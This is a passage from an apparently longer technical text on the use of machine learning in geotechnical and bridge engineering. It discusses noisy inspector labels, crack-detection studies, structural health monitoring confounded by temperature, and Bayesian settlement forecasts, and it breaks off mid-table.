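with six inputs: slope height and angle, cohesion, friction angle, unit weight and a measure of water pressure. The priors on the coefficients were vague and centred on zero, so before seeing any data the model treated a steeper slope as equally likely to be safer or more dangerous. Any engineer could have supplied the sign. After training on 66 cases, the model ranked the other 29 well, with a 93% chance of placing a random failed slope above a random stable one. With only five training cases the figure was 82%.

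The team used engineering knowledge at the next step, to assume the soil properties missing from Network Rail's records. The records gave them 301 combinations of slope height and angle, 74 of them from slopes that had failed. They gave every slope the strength of London Clay in one of three states (fresh, softened by age, or already sheared by an earlier slip), with either good or poor drainage. For the recorded failures, the predicted probability of failure was lowest with the fresh strength and highest with the sheared strength, so the team concluded that the clay had weakened. That agrees with what geotechnical engineers know about old clay cuttings, but the comparison was almost bound to give this result. Weaker soil raises the predicted probability of failure for every slope, so a check against failures alone will always favour the weakest soil. A proper test would have included slopes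 known to have stood for a century, but the stability of the other 227 was unknown.

The predicted probabilities also reflect the 57% failure rate of the published cases, which is far above that of a working railway. If 1% of an owner's slopes fail over the period of interest, an analyst can correct for this by multiplying the predicted odds by (0.01/0.99) / (54/41), which changes a prediction of 40% to about 0.5%. The correction does not change the order of the slopes, and Trinidad González and colleagues propose using the model to rank slopes for further investigation. They would still analyse an individual slope by traditional methods.

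An engineer reading the list of cases in their appendix could find that more than 20 slopes appear twice, with the same outcome and almost identical height, angle, friction angle and unit weight, but with cohesion about three times as large in one entry as in the other. This looks like an old conversion error that was copied from one compilation to the next. With a random split, there is about a 70% chance that the duplicate of a test case is in the training set, so the 93% is probably too favourable. The duplicates would also teach the model that tripling the cohesion doesn't affect whether a slope stands, which contradicts basic soil mechanics.

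## Inspecting structures and labelling damage

An inspector's mistake is much harder to find than a duplicate entry in a database, because the inspector's report is usually the only record of the structure's condition. The owner uses that record to decide whether to repair a bridge, restrict its traffic or leave it until the next inspection. Years later, an analyst may use the same record as a label, the answer given with a training example. Models that predict deterioration learn from inspectors' condition ratings, and crack detectors learn from photographs on which someone has outlined the cracks.

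Some decisions also depend on how a second person reads the inspector's notes. For *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, Campbell had five inspectors examine one badly corroded truss member and four engineers calculate its load rating, the load it can safely carry. The inspectors differed widely in how they recorded the remaining thickness of the steel, and the engineers differed in how they interpreted the inspection reports and applied the code. A model trained on load ratings would learn from both sets of differences.

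### How consistent condition ratings are

American inspectors rate a bridge's deck, its superstructure (the girders or trusses under the deck) and its substructure (the piers and abutments) on a scale from 0 to 9. The federal government uses the ratings to forecast spending, divide funds among states and decide which projects qualify for aid. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first thorough test of these ratings. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges with the same instructions and tools, and without a machine-learning model.

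In six of the tasks, each inspector made a routine inspection of a bridge and rated its three parts. Each of the 18 parts received between 44 and 49 ratings, and a typical part received four or five different ratings. The agency predicts, from a normal curve fitted to the results, that 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average for that bridge and 95% within two.

In the sample itself, 89% of ratings fell within one point of a reference rating assigned by the agency's own specialists. Most of the difference between this figure and the 68% comes from ratings being whole numbers. If the average is 5.8, only ratings of 5 and 6 are within one point of it, whereas 4, 5 and 6 are all within one point of a reference rating of 5. Only 42% of ratings matched the reference exactly. The inspectors disagreed with each other so often that at most 52% of their ratings could have been right,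 even if the reference ratings were wrong.

The published counts imply that two inspectors picked at random would give the same part the same rating about 38% of the time, and that the second would give a higher rating about 31% of the time. An unchanged part would therefore appear to have improved in nearly a third of repeat inspections. In practice this would happen less often, because 44 of the 49 inspectors said they study earlier reports before visiting a bridge. Studying those reports makes ratings more consistent over time, but it also lets one inspector's error influence the next rating.

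Inspectors also erred systematically, rating parts in poorer condition (a reference rating of 5 or below) 0.55 points too high on average and parts in better condition 0.25 points too low. The Federal Highway Administration concludes that inspectors hesitate to use either end of the scale. If the reference ratings are right, a model trained on inspectors' ratings like these will learn to overrate bridges in poor condition.

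Inspectors did far worse at finding cracks in welds. In a close-up inspection of a steel bridge, they examined details with small weld cracks more than 300 times and correctly identified a crack only 12 times. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 identifications. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Graybeal, Phares and Rolander (2002), in *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges*, conclude from the same study that inspectors are likely to note widespread defects but unlikely to detect local ones such as cracks. An analyst who trains a crack detector on old inspection reports should therefore not assume that a weld with no reported crack had none.

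The inspectors had about ten years' experience on average and inspected some 380 bridges a year. None of them rated themselves below average.

### The Purdue crack study

The weld result did not show how long a crack has to be before an inspector will probably see it. Engineers describe this with the probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size. To measure it for *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (2019), Campbell, Snyder and colleagues built a frame at Purdue that resembled a two-span highway bridge and hung steel specimens from it about 25 feet (7.6 m) above the ground. Inspectors worked from a lift, wore safety equipment and had to reach around wooden cross braces, as they would on a real bridge.

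The 30 inspectors came from the Indiana and Illinois transport departments, private firms and federal agencies. The painted part of the course had 147 specimens with 70 cracks, 0.5 to 5.4 inches (13 to 137 mm) long. An inspection took just over four hours on average. A false call is a report of a defect where there is none.

| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracks found, out of 70 | 22 (31%) | 46 (65%) | 60 (86%) |
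| False calls | 14 | 90 | 268 |

Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks. The share of an inspector's calls that were real cracks ranged from 13% to 75%. Dividing the mean number of cracks found by the mean number of calls gives about one real crack for every three calls. If these calls had been used as training labels, most of the areas labelled as cracks would have been sound steel.

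Inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting a crack 1 inch (25 mm) long and a 90% chance of detecting one 5.5 inches (140 mm) long. The 5.5-inch figure is uncertain because it is just beyond the length of the longest crack on the frame, and the results were too scattered for Campbell and colleagues to give it a confidence limit. Three inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, and excluding them reduces the length for a 90% chance of detection to 4.5 inches.

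Detection rates fell slightly with experience, by about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 2 points over ten years. This is far smaller than the gap between the worst inspector and the best. A likely explanation is that most of the inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, so their experience had given them little practice in recognising them.

Inspectors who took longer tended to find more cracks, but an extra hour was associated with an increase of only about 4 percentage points in the share found. Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test before they qualify, because nothing else the team measured predicted performance well.

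The study is an imperfect guide to performance in the field. The task was probably easier than real work in some ways, because the inspectors knew they were being tested, were warned that any specimen could be cracked, and had far more cracks to find than on an ordinary bridge. It was harder in other ways. The specimens carried no load, whereas traffic opens and closes cracks in a real bridge, which keeps their surfaces fresh and visible. On bare weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, the first 11 inspectors found only 11% of the cracks. The team then dropped that part of the course because rust was covering the cracks. It also dropped an inspection from the ground, in which inspectors had found 4% of the cracks. The false-call figures somewhat overstate the inspectors' errors, since they include places marked only as possible cracks for follow-up.

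The estimate that inspectors detect half of 1-inch cracks is probably too optimistic for real fatigue cracks. The team grew most of the test cracks by repeatedly loading the steel, but cut the 19 at rivet holes with a machine. Those 19 included 17 of the 24 shortest cracks, and inspectors were about 16 percentage points more likely to find them than other cracks of the same length. An extra inch of length also raised the chance of detection by about 16 points, so a fatigue crack elsewhere may have to be roughly an inch longer than a crack at a rivet hole to have the same chance of being found.

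### Misses that inspectors share

A second inspection seems an obvious remedy. If each inspector finds 65% of the cracks and their misses are independent, both miss a given crack with probability 0.35 × 0.35, so together they find

1 − 0.35² ≈ 0.88,

or 88% of the cracks.

All 30 inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 30 missing a given crack would have been about 2 in 100 trillion. The longest of the three, at the edge of a weld on a cover plate, was 3.25 inches (83 mm) long, yet 23 of the inspectors found the shortest crack on the frame, a half-inch cut at a rivet hole. How easily inspectors found a crack depended on its type and position as well as its length.

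These are correlated errors, like those of the language models whose repeated answers added almost nothing. Suppose 90% of inspectors find each crack in the easier half of a set and 40% find each crack in the harder half. The average is still 65%, but two inspectors together find 99% of the easy cracks and 64% of the hard ones, or about 82% overall. Adding more inspectors raises the total only slowly, because they mostly find the easy cracks again. On the Purdue frame, all 30 inspectors together found no more than 67 of the 70 cracks. A second inspector also adds her own false calls, 90 on average, which someone has to check.

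The same reasoning applies if the second inspector is a machine-learning model. A model helps most when it finds cracks that people overlook, but one trained on inspectors' labels may well miss the same cracks. If the Purdue inspectors had labelled the training photographs, they would have labelled the 3.25-inch crack as sound steel. A missed crack can go unreported for years, as one did on the I-40 bridge at Memphis.

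### The limit that noisy ratings set

Random errors in ratings also limit how well a model can appear to perform. Suppose the ratings in an owner's records have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across all bridges, and that inspectors' random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. (The Federal Highway Administration found a standard deviation of 0.95 for the differences from its reference ratings.) If the errors are unrelated to the true condition, the variances add, and the largest share of the variance in single ratings that a model can explain is

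1 − 1² / 1.5² ≈ 0.56.

A model that predicted the true condition of every bridge perfectly would therefore explain only 56% of the variance in the ratings, with a typical error of one point. A model that explains 50% achieves about 90% of that maximum. Developers who judge it mediocre could work for years to improve it when they should be improving the ratings.

Averaging several independent ratings of each test bridge raises the limit. The true conditions in this example have a variance of 1.5² − 1² = 1.25, and the errors in an average of n ratings have a variance of 1/n, so the limit is

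1.25 / (1.25 + 1/n).

This gives 71% for two ratings, 79% for three and 86% for five. An owner with a small budget can get most of the benefit by collecting repeated ratings for a few hundred test bridges and leaving single ratings in the training set. A model trained on enough bridges can average out random errors in its labels, but not a bias that the raters share.

A score well above the limit should make an engineer suspicious. If the model's inputs include the previous rating, and inspectors who had read the earlier report repeated its errors, the model may score well partly because it predicts the inspectors' mistakes.

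### Getting better labels

The simplest remedy is to have several people label the same thing independently, but their labels still have to be combined. The Federal Highway Administration tested how well inspection teams could map delamination, where a layer of concrete has separated inside a bridge deck. The teams dragged chains across the deck, listened for a hollow sound and drew the delaminated areas on a plan. The agency's specialists estimated that 19% of the deck was delaminated, and only 5 of the 22 teams came within five percentage points of that figure. The agency then overlaid the teams' plans.

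| Areas included | Share of deck |
| --- | --- |
| Marked by at least one team | 69% |
| Marked by at least three teams | 40% |
| Marked by at least five teams | 21% |
| Specialists' map | 19% |

The areas marked by at least five teams matched the specialists' map fairly well in position as well as size, so combining many poor maps produced a reasonably good one. However, nobody could have known that five was the right number without the specialists' map. A stricter rule would have failed badly, because at least 15 teams agreed on only about 0.4 m² of the deck. Teams had no lined paper and could not mark the concrete, so some probably drew the same bad patch in slightly different places.

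Majority voting, a common way to merge labels, is unreliable when most people miss most defects, because the majority will usually label a damaged area as sound. It is better to choose how many votes are needed to mark damage by using a test area whose true condition is known, and then apply that threshold elsewhere.

Adjudication means sending disagreements to another person to decide from the evidence. It works well for borderline cases, such as whether a dark line is a crack or a stain. But an adjudicator who sees only the disagreements won't see a crack that everyone missed. Owners tend to give the job to their most senior inspector, but the Purdue results don't support choosing by seniority. A score on a practical test would be a better criterion. The analyst should also keep the original labels, because a detail the inspectors disagreed about deserves less confidence than one they agreed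 on.

Analysts can also estimate how each labeller tends to err. For condition ratings, a simple model is

rᵢⱼ = tᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where rᵢⱼ is the rating that inspector j gives bridge i, tᵢ is the bridge's true condition, bⱼ is the inspector's usual leaning and eᵢⱼ is the remaining random error. If one inspector usually rates half a point high and another half a point low, a 6 from the first and a 5 from the second both suggest a condition of 5.5. The Federal Highway Administration's data support the idea of a personal leaning. For 83% of the inspectors, the average errors on decks and on superstructures were in the same direction.

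To estimate each inspector's bias, the analyst needs different inspectors to rate some of the same bridges. If one inspector covers the coast and another the hills, the analyst can't tell whether the coastal inspector is stricter or the coastal bridges are worse. Even with overlap, the model can estimate only how inspectors differ from one another. If they all overrate poor decks by half a point, the analyst needs an outside reference to detect the error.

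For cracks, the equivalent is to estimate how often each labeller finds real cracks and how often they make false calls. The Purdue inspectors' calls differed so much in reliability that weighting them equally in training would make little sense.

Physical tests give the most reliable labels. A crew can apply dye or magnetic particles to a suspected crack in steel, or drill a core from a deck that sounds hollow. Owners already do this for some suspected defects, but testing only those corrects false calls without finding missed defects. To find the missed ones, owners also have to test places that inspectors called sound. If a crew tests 60 randomly chosen "sound" welds and finds no cracks, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such welds are cracked, provided the test itself rarely misses a crack. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 welds with no cracks found.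 Specimens with known cracks, like those at Purdue, are a cheaper source of reliable labels, though a model trained only on them may not work on dirty steel in poor light.

Size labels need checking too. On average, the Purdue inspectors underestimated crack lengths in the girder webs by 0.37 inches and overestimated them at cover-plate welds by 0.51 inches. The errors had a standard deviation of more than an inch in both cases. A model trained on these lengths would learn a different bias for each type of crack.

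### Inspectors working with a detector

An inspector using a detector may do better than she would alone but worse than the detector would alone, so the pair should be compared with whichever does better alone. Suppose an inspector finds 65% of cracks and a detector finds 80%. If she searches the whole structure herself as well as checking the detector's marks, and their misses are independent, together they find 93%. If she only checks the marks and wrongly rejects a tenth of the real cracks among them, they find 72%. Checking only the marks is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of any, instead of checking for oneself.

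*Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people carried out a simulated drone inspection of a bridge, with and without an AI aid that was 80% accurate. The researchers recorded biometric data and behaviour, including where people looked. Vigilance, mental effort and gaze patterns were related to performance, and the patterns associated with missing something were specific to each condition. This suggests that an inspector who learned to search alone may need retraining to work with a detector. The findings about attention don't show whether the person and the aid together did better than the aid would have done alone.

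In her dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance*, Dalilian (2024) trained neural networks to predict when an inspector would fail to detect a crack, using the inspector's brain activity and eye movements and the drone's control inputs. A warning based on this prediction could prompt the inspector to look again at a stretch of bridge where a crack detector had found nothing.

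A later pilot study, *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), reports scores for people with and without a detector. After brief training in recognising cracks, six people drove a small robot around an enclosed area and counted the cracks in printed pictures of concrete. Each made one three-minute run with a plain video feed and another in which a detector drew boxes around suspected cracks. Half started with the detector, and the team moved the pictures between runs.

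Mean accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and all six participants improved. Their ratings of mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 on a ten-point scale, but frustration hardly changed, partly because of false alarms and a lag in the display. Both runs had the same time limit, so the experiment could not show whether the detector saved time. Participants reported a total count, so a false call could cancel out a missed crack, and the results do not separate the two kinds of error.

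The people with the detector clearly did better than the people without it. Kim and colleagues did not run the detector alone on the same pictures, so we don't know whether the people using it also did better than the detector by itself. The detector had scored 81.6% on a set of validation images, but that figure combines precision and recall, so it can't be compared with the 90%. One more three-minute run, with nobody checking the boxes, would have provided the comparison. Even that result might not apply to real inspections, because printed pictures on a barrier are much easier to search than the underside of a dirty bridge.

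Japan requires a close visual inspection of road bridges every five years, but experienced inspectors are becoming scarce. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* (Murata, Koizumi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that divides the work between a model and an inspector. The model marks possible cracks on photographs of a concrete deck. The inspector decides where to look more closely, then measures the cracks on site and judges the deck's condition. The model does not estimate crack width, because inspectors' measurements are the official values.

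The team tested the model on six images and allowed marks to be up to 0.3 mm out of place. It found between 53% and 70% of the crack pixels, and between 34% and 74% of the pixels it marked were cracks. These percentages measure pixels rather than whole cracks, so a model that marks half of a long crack in pieces can still show the inspector where it is. Murata and colleagues report that the model rarely missed a continuous crack altogether. It was least accurate on decks with efflorescence, the white salt deposits left by seeping water, which can look ambiguous even to the people who label the images.

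No inspectors took part in the test, so it does not show how many cracks an inspector would find with the model or how long the work would take. The team designed the model to favour false alarms over misses and expects inspectors to reject the false alarms. This is sensible if inspectors still search the unmarked areas, but the procedure is meant to replace an exhaustive search with checks of marked places. An inspector who follows it will find few of the cracks that the model misses. The team's planned field trial should therefore include decks with known cracks that the model does not mark.

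Inspectors have used augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view, on real bridges, though mainly to measure and record defects. *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections* (Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset application developed for Virginia's transport department, refined in experiments with undergraduates and then tried with three state inspectors on a concrete bridge in Roanoke. Measuring with the headset took less mental effort than using a tape measure and crack ruler. More automation made measurement faster but tended to make it less accurate, and results were best overall when the inspector could correct the computer's outline of a defect.

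Gabbard and Sarlo, in *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, came to a similar conclusion in New Mexico, where inspectors from the state's transport department tried a related application on a bridge at Socorro. Fully automatic crack measurement was not very usable, so the team settled on a version in which the inspector guides the computer and can bypass it. An early version could measure cracks to within a few millimetres from a sharp close-up photograph. That is accurate enough for length but much too coarse for width, since a few tenths of a millimetre can matter in reinforced concrete. A related Virginia Tech thesis, *Human Computer Interaction Design for Assisted Bridge Inspections via Augmented Reality*, found that users preferred to be able to correct the computer vision, which can perform poorly when site conditions are not ideal.

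The accuracy figures in these trials are for measuring defects, and the inspectors' reactions are about ease of use. Neither shows whether a headset would help someone notice a crack. A project described by Caltrans, California's transport department, may come closer to answering that, because it applies augmented reality and computer vision to fatigue cracks in steel bridges.

Better pictures alone may not be enough to make inspectors' results consistent. Campbell also ran 23 drone-assisted inspections of the Purdue specimens, four in the field and 19 at a desk, and the results varied widely, as they had for inspections from the lift. If a developer tests a detector with two or three inspectors, the choice of inspectors could easily affect the result more than the detector does. Each inspector should therefore work both with and without the detector, on different but equally difficult sets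 of cracks.

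## Reading monitoring data that are noisy or incomplete

Inspectors visit a bridge every few years. Sensors can take readings every hour, so owners use structural health monitoring to detect damage that begins between visits. But the readings also change with frost, sunshine, traffic and the condition of the sensors. Before an owner closes a lane because of a reading, an engineer has to check that the sensor works, allow for the weather, account for any missing hours of data and judge whether what remains is a real change in the structure.

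### Checking the sensors

Much of the evidence comes from Z24, a concrete road bridge over the Swiss motorway between Bern and Zürich. It was in fairly good condition, according to ISHMII's *Bridge Z24*, but had to make way for a new railway. Researchers could therefore monitor it for a year and then damage it in stages before its demolition in 1998. Sixteen accelerometers recorded its vibrations every hour. *Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that some of them drifted considerably and a few failed.

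Software can catch crude faults, such as a channel that reads exactly zero while lorries cross, but subtler faults need someone who knows the installation. If one accelerometer drifts while its neighbours a few metres away stay steady, the fault is probably in the sensor, because a stiff concrete girder can hardly move at just one point. An engineer may also remember that the sensor sits under a leaking joint, which could explain the drift.

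*System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions* (2021) tests a damage detector on data from the Z24 bridge. The detector's developers first removed dead and faulty channels by hand, keeping the 18 that had no visible defects in any of the 15 bridge states they used. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an owner cannot know in advance which sensors will fail, so a detector will probably be less accurate in service than on channels chosen this way.

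### Frost and damage at the Z24 bridge

A structure's natural frequencies are the rates at which it vibrates when something disturbs it and then leaves it alone. For a simple structure of stiffness k and mass m,

f = (1/2π) √(k/m),

so damage that reduces the stiffness lowers the frequency. A 5% fall in frequency corresponds to a loss of about 10% in stiffness. A real bridge has many natural frequencies, each with its own pattern of movement, or mode.

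*Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* (Brincker, Andersen and Zhang, 2002) gives the Z24 frequencies after each stage of damage. The first stages lowered one pier. Later ones included breaking away concrete and cutting the tendons, the steel cables that hold a prestressed bridge in compression.

| State of the bridge | Mode 1 (Hz) | Mode 3 (Hz) | Mode 5 (Hz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
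| Before any damage | 3.88 | 9.83 | 12.70 |
| Pier lowered by 20 mm | 3.87 | 9.84 | 12.83 |
| Pier lowered by 95 mm | 3.69 | 9.25 | 12.12 |
| Second reference measurement | 3.86 | 9.78 | 12.50 |
| Just before the tendons were cut | 3.84 | 9.75 | 11.70 |
| After the third round of tendon cuts | 3.83 | 9.72 | 11.71 |

Lowering the pier by 95 mm reduced the bridge's first natural frequency by 4.9%. Cutting the tendons hardly changed any of the three frequencies, although a bridge without its tendons is in serious danger. Brincker and colleagues explain that frequencies depend on stiffness, not strength. An engineer who knows this will not take a steady frequency as proof that the tendons are intact, and will ask for another kind of measurement to check them.

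Temperature affected the vibration frequencies of the Z24 bridge much more than damage did. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature at about 30% and that of damage at about 7%, in a year when the air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C. Suppose a frequency is 4.00 Hz in mild weather and a hard frost raises it by the full 30%, to 5.20 Hz. Damage that lowers it by 7% then brings it to 4.84 Hz, which is still 21% higher than the undamaged bridge's frequency in mild weather.

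A model built without this knowledge can raise false alarms or miss damage. If its training data end before winter, it will flag the first frost as an anomaly and keep raising alarms until the thaw. If the data cover the whole year but include no temperature readings, it will accept any frequency between 4.00 and 5.20 Hz as normal, and damage that occurs in January will go unnoticed until spring.

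Adding temperature as an input may not be enough either. At Z24 the relationship between temperature and frequency bends near the freezing point, because the asphalt on the deck stiffens when it freezes. A straight line fitted to data from mild weather therefore predicts too low a frequency in frost. Limongelli and colleagues describe a model that allowed for the bend, using the air temperature and temperatures at six points in the bridge as inputs. Its developers trained it on 1,500 values from the first eight months and used the difference between measured and predicted values as a sign of damage. Before the damage, this difference stayed within its limits apart from isolated outliers. Afterwards it shifted and stayed shifted.

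Engineers can help here by insisting on thermometers in the structure and a training period that includes a frost. If the owner cannot wait for a frost, a physics-based model can supply data for the missing conditions. Civil Research Group (2022) describes training a Gaussian process on a hybrid data set, built with the help of finite-element models, to cover a plausible range of conditions. This replaces missing measurements with the modeller's assumptions about how frost affects the bridge, so measurements from the first real winter will also test those assumptions.

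After an alarm, the engineer needs to know where to look. Limongelli and colleagues located the lowered pier by comparing the shape of the vibrating deck with a smooth curve, since a local loss of stiffness makes the shape less smooth. This worked with one vibration mode and with five. With a further mode, the method still found the pier but also gave two false locations at the ends of the bridge. An engineer therefore has to decide which modes are reliable enough to include.

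### Scatter that changes with temperature

Temperature can change how much the readings scatter, as well as their average. For one sensor, a full correction of a reading x at temperature T is

s = (x − m(T)) / σ(T),

where m(T) is the average reading at that temperature and σ(T) is the usual scatter around it. A reading 6 units above average is alarming if σ is 2 and unremarkable if σ is 6. A model with a single σ for the whole year will raise false alarms at temperatures where readings scatter widely and miss changes where they scatter little. With several sensors, the correlations between them can also vary with temperature.

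In *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on a 50 m concrete bridge in Hamburg with six strain sensors. They fitted three corrections to readings from July 2023 to February 2024. The first removed the strongest shared pattern in the readings, which they assumed temperature had caused. The second subtracted the average strain at each temperature. The third also corrected the scatter and correlations. The team then placed sandbags at midspan, first 680 kg for ten days, then 1,420 kg and finally 2,160 kg.

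To detect small lasting changes, they tracked a running average,

ωᵢ = (1 − κ) ωᵢ₋₁ + κ xᵢ,

in which κ is the weight on the newest reading. With κ = 0.2 and independent readings, the running average scatters only a third as much as single readings do, so a lasting shift stands out more clearly. Strain readings from neighbouring hours are not independent, so the team set the alarm limits by resampling whole days.

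| Weight κ | False alarms, shared pattern removed | False alarms, average corrected | False alarms, full correction | Readings with sandbags detected, full correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 85 | 92 | 21 | 64% |

The two simpler corrections never detected the sandbags, even at the heaviest load. They gave false alarms in early December, when the temperature was below 5 °C. The full correction gave its false alarms in mid-October at around 10 °C, where there were few readings to learn from.

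The full correction was clearly better, but choosing κ still involves a trade-off, because the setting that detected every reading with sandbags also produced more false alarms than either simpler method. The October and December alarms fell within the period used to fit the corrections, so a new winter could bring more. Sandbags add load without weakening anything, so a crack could change the strains differently.

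### Gaps and outliers

The Hamburg correction needs temperature readings, and Neumann and colleagues got unreliable results or none where these were too infrequent. If a modem drops hours of data at random, the gaps are harmless because the remaining hours still represent the bridge fairly. But if a strain gauge tends to fail when strains are high, the surviving record understates the peaks, and collecting more years of data this way will not correct the error.

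A gap can itself be evidence of damage. Suppose a storm has a 2% chance of damaging a bridge. A sensor beside a vulnerable joint goes dead in 10% of the storms that do no damage and in 50% of those that do, because the movement that damages the joint also snaps the cable. If the sensor goes dead in a storm, then

P(damage | gap) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.09.

The missing reading raises the probability of damage from 2% to 9%. An analyst who fills the gap by interpolating between the calm days on either side discards this evidence. The failure probabilities in this calculation have to come from someone who knows how the sensor and its cable are attached.

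Filling a gap in one sensor's data from the other sensors can hide damage. The usual method predicts the missing reading from relationships learned while the structure was sound, so the filled value tends to look normal even if the structure has since been damaged. It is safer to leave the gap and run the test on the remaining sensors. Filling in an hour of air temperature from a nearby weather station does little harm, provided the record marks the value as filled.

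Gaps can also have a harmless physical cause. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) reports that one lengthwise mode of a bridge disappeared with the seasons, and attributes this to thermal expansion of the deck, which changed how the ends were held. Software set up to find the same modes all year would treat the missing one as a fault, but an engineer can check whether thermal expansion has closed the joints.

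Outliers raise the same problem. Dervilis, Worden and Cross (2015), in *On robust regression analysis*, point out that outliers can have benign or malign causes, so an analyst needs to understand where they come from. Many data-cleaning routines delete any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the first Z24 frequency, after correction for temperature, had a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz, the 0.19 Hz drop caused by lowering the pier by 95 mm would be nearly five standard deviations, and such a routine would delete the readings that revealed the damage.

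Analysts have good reason to reduce the influence of outliers when they fit the baseline, because a few bad readings can distort it, but they should not apply the same filter to new readings. The engineer can keep the raw record and allow readings to be deleted only if someone states a physical cause, such as a crane parked on the deck. She should also check the readings that follow an odd one. A single odd hour between normal ones is probably a measurement fault or a heavy vehicle, whereas a concrete bridge that has lost stiffness will usually give odd readings the next day too.

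### The observational method

Engineers can use measurements to adjust a design during construction. Ralph Peck set out the best-known version of this approach, the observational method, in 1969. The engineer predicts the most likely behaviour of the ground and the worst behaviour she considers plausible. She chooses what to measure, sets trigger levels and decides in advance what the builders will do if a reading reaches one. As readings arrive, she revises the prediction and, if necessary, the design.

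A trigger level has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a wall can safely move 60 mm, is moving by 2 mm a day, and the contractor needs five days to install extra props. If the survey is accurate to 3 mm, the trigger should be no higher than

60 − 2 × 5 − 3 = 47 mm.

The trigger should be lower if the movement is faster or the contractor is slower to respond. The method does not work if the structure can fail suddenly, as a brittle one may, because the readings then give no useful warning.

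In the Bayesian form of the method, the engineer's first prediction becomes a prior on the soil parameters x. A physics-based calculation F(x) gives the settlement for each set of parameters, and each measurement d differs from it by an error e:

d = F(x) + e.

Bayes' theorem then updates the parameters, which give a new forecast. If a wall starts to fail, the updated parameters will describe weaker soil that explains the movement, and the next readings will agree with the forecast. This agreement can create a false sense of safety, because it shows only that the model now fits the wall's movement. Trigger levels should therefore depend on how much movement the structure can withstand, and raising them needs a separate justification, as the revisions at Nicoll Highway showed.

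### Forecasts for the Ballina embankment

In *Settlement Predictions of a Trial Embankment on Ballina Clay*, Huang, Huang and colleagues applied this updating to the 3 m high trial embankment at Ballina and compared it with two simpler methods that extend the settlement curve without any soil parameters.

One of these, the Asaoka method, takes settlements at equal time steps and fits a straight line between each value and the one before:

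δₙ = β₀ + β δₙ₋₁.

Settlement stops when δₙ equals δₙ₋₁, so the final settlement is β₀ / (1 − β). If β is close to 1, a small error in β changes the forecast a lot. For example, reducing β from 0.95 to 0.94 with the same β₀ lowers the forecast by 17%. The hyperbolic method assumes that time divided by settlement plots as a straight line against time.

| Days of readings | Method | Forecast of final settlement (m) | Difference from measured 1.429 m |
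| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Asaoka, 20-day steps | 1.05 | −27% |
| 200 | Asaoka, 10-day steps | 1.25 | −13% |
| 215 | Hyperbolic | 1.255 | −12% |
| 215 | Bayesian | 1.531 | +7% |
| 797 | Bayesian | 1.434 | +0.3% |
| 974 | Hyperbolic | 1.44 | +1% |
| 1,000 | Asaoka, 50-day steps | 1.32 | −8% |
| 1,000 | Asaoka, 100-day steps | 1.40 | −2% |

At around 200 days, when the clay was about half consolidated, the Bayesian forecast was the closest. An update after 76 days had improved on the prior but still had a large error. The good forecasts after 800 days or more are less impressive because most of the settlement had already happened. The analyst's choice between 10-day and 20-day steps changed the early Asaoka forecast by 0.20 m, twice the Bayesian forecast's error.

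Huang and colleagues made all these forecasts after the embankment had settled, so they are Class C predictions. An engineer on site at day 215 would have had three forecasts between 1.25 and 1.53 m and a fourth at 1.05 m, with no way of knowing which was best. She might have preferred the Bayesian one because it used the soil layers and the loading history, which the others did not use.

The updated soil parameters deserve much less trust than the forecast. The model had 27 unknowns and only surface settlements to fit them to, so many combinations fitted about equally well. For the thickest layer of soft clay, the average estimate of compressibility began at 0.58, fell to 0.16 after 117 days, rose to 0.76 after 384 and reached 0.94 after 797. The clay itself cannot have changed like that, so an engineer should not use such a value to design the next embankment. The paper also limits one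 factor to between 0.6 and 1.0 in its prior but reports updated averages as high as 1.2. Bayesian updating cannot move an average outside the prior's range, so either the stated range or the reported averages must be wrong.

### Deciding whether to inspect

Monitoring is useful only if it can change what the owner does. Di Francesco (2025), in *Risk management in the era of data-centric engineering*, argues that people are poor at weighing data in their heads, and that experts should instead define the decision by setting out the options, the possible states of the structure and what each outcome would cost. An analyst can then calculate the value of information, which is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the owner gets the information before deciding.

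*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) sets up such a decision for the Z24 bridge. The costs are illustrative and have no currency, but one unit can be read as €1,000. A repair costs 100 and an inspection 30. At the next time step, a sound bridge earns 10, early damage costs 50 and advanced damage costs 1,000. Early damage left alone has a 20% chance of becoming advanced, so the expected result of leaving it is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −240. The other expected results are calculated in the same way.

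| | Bridge is sound | Bridge has early damage |
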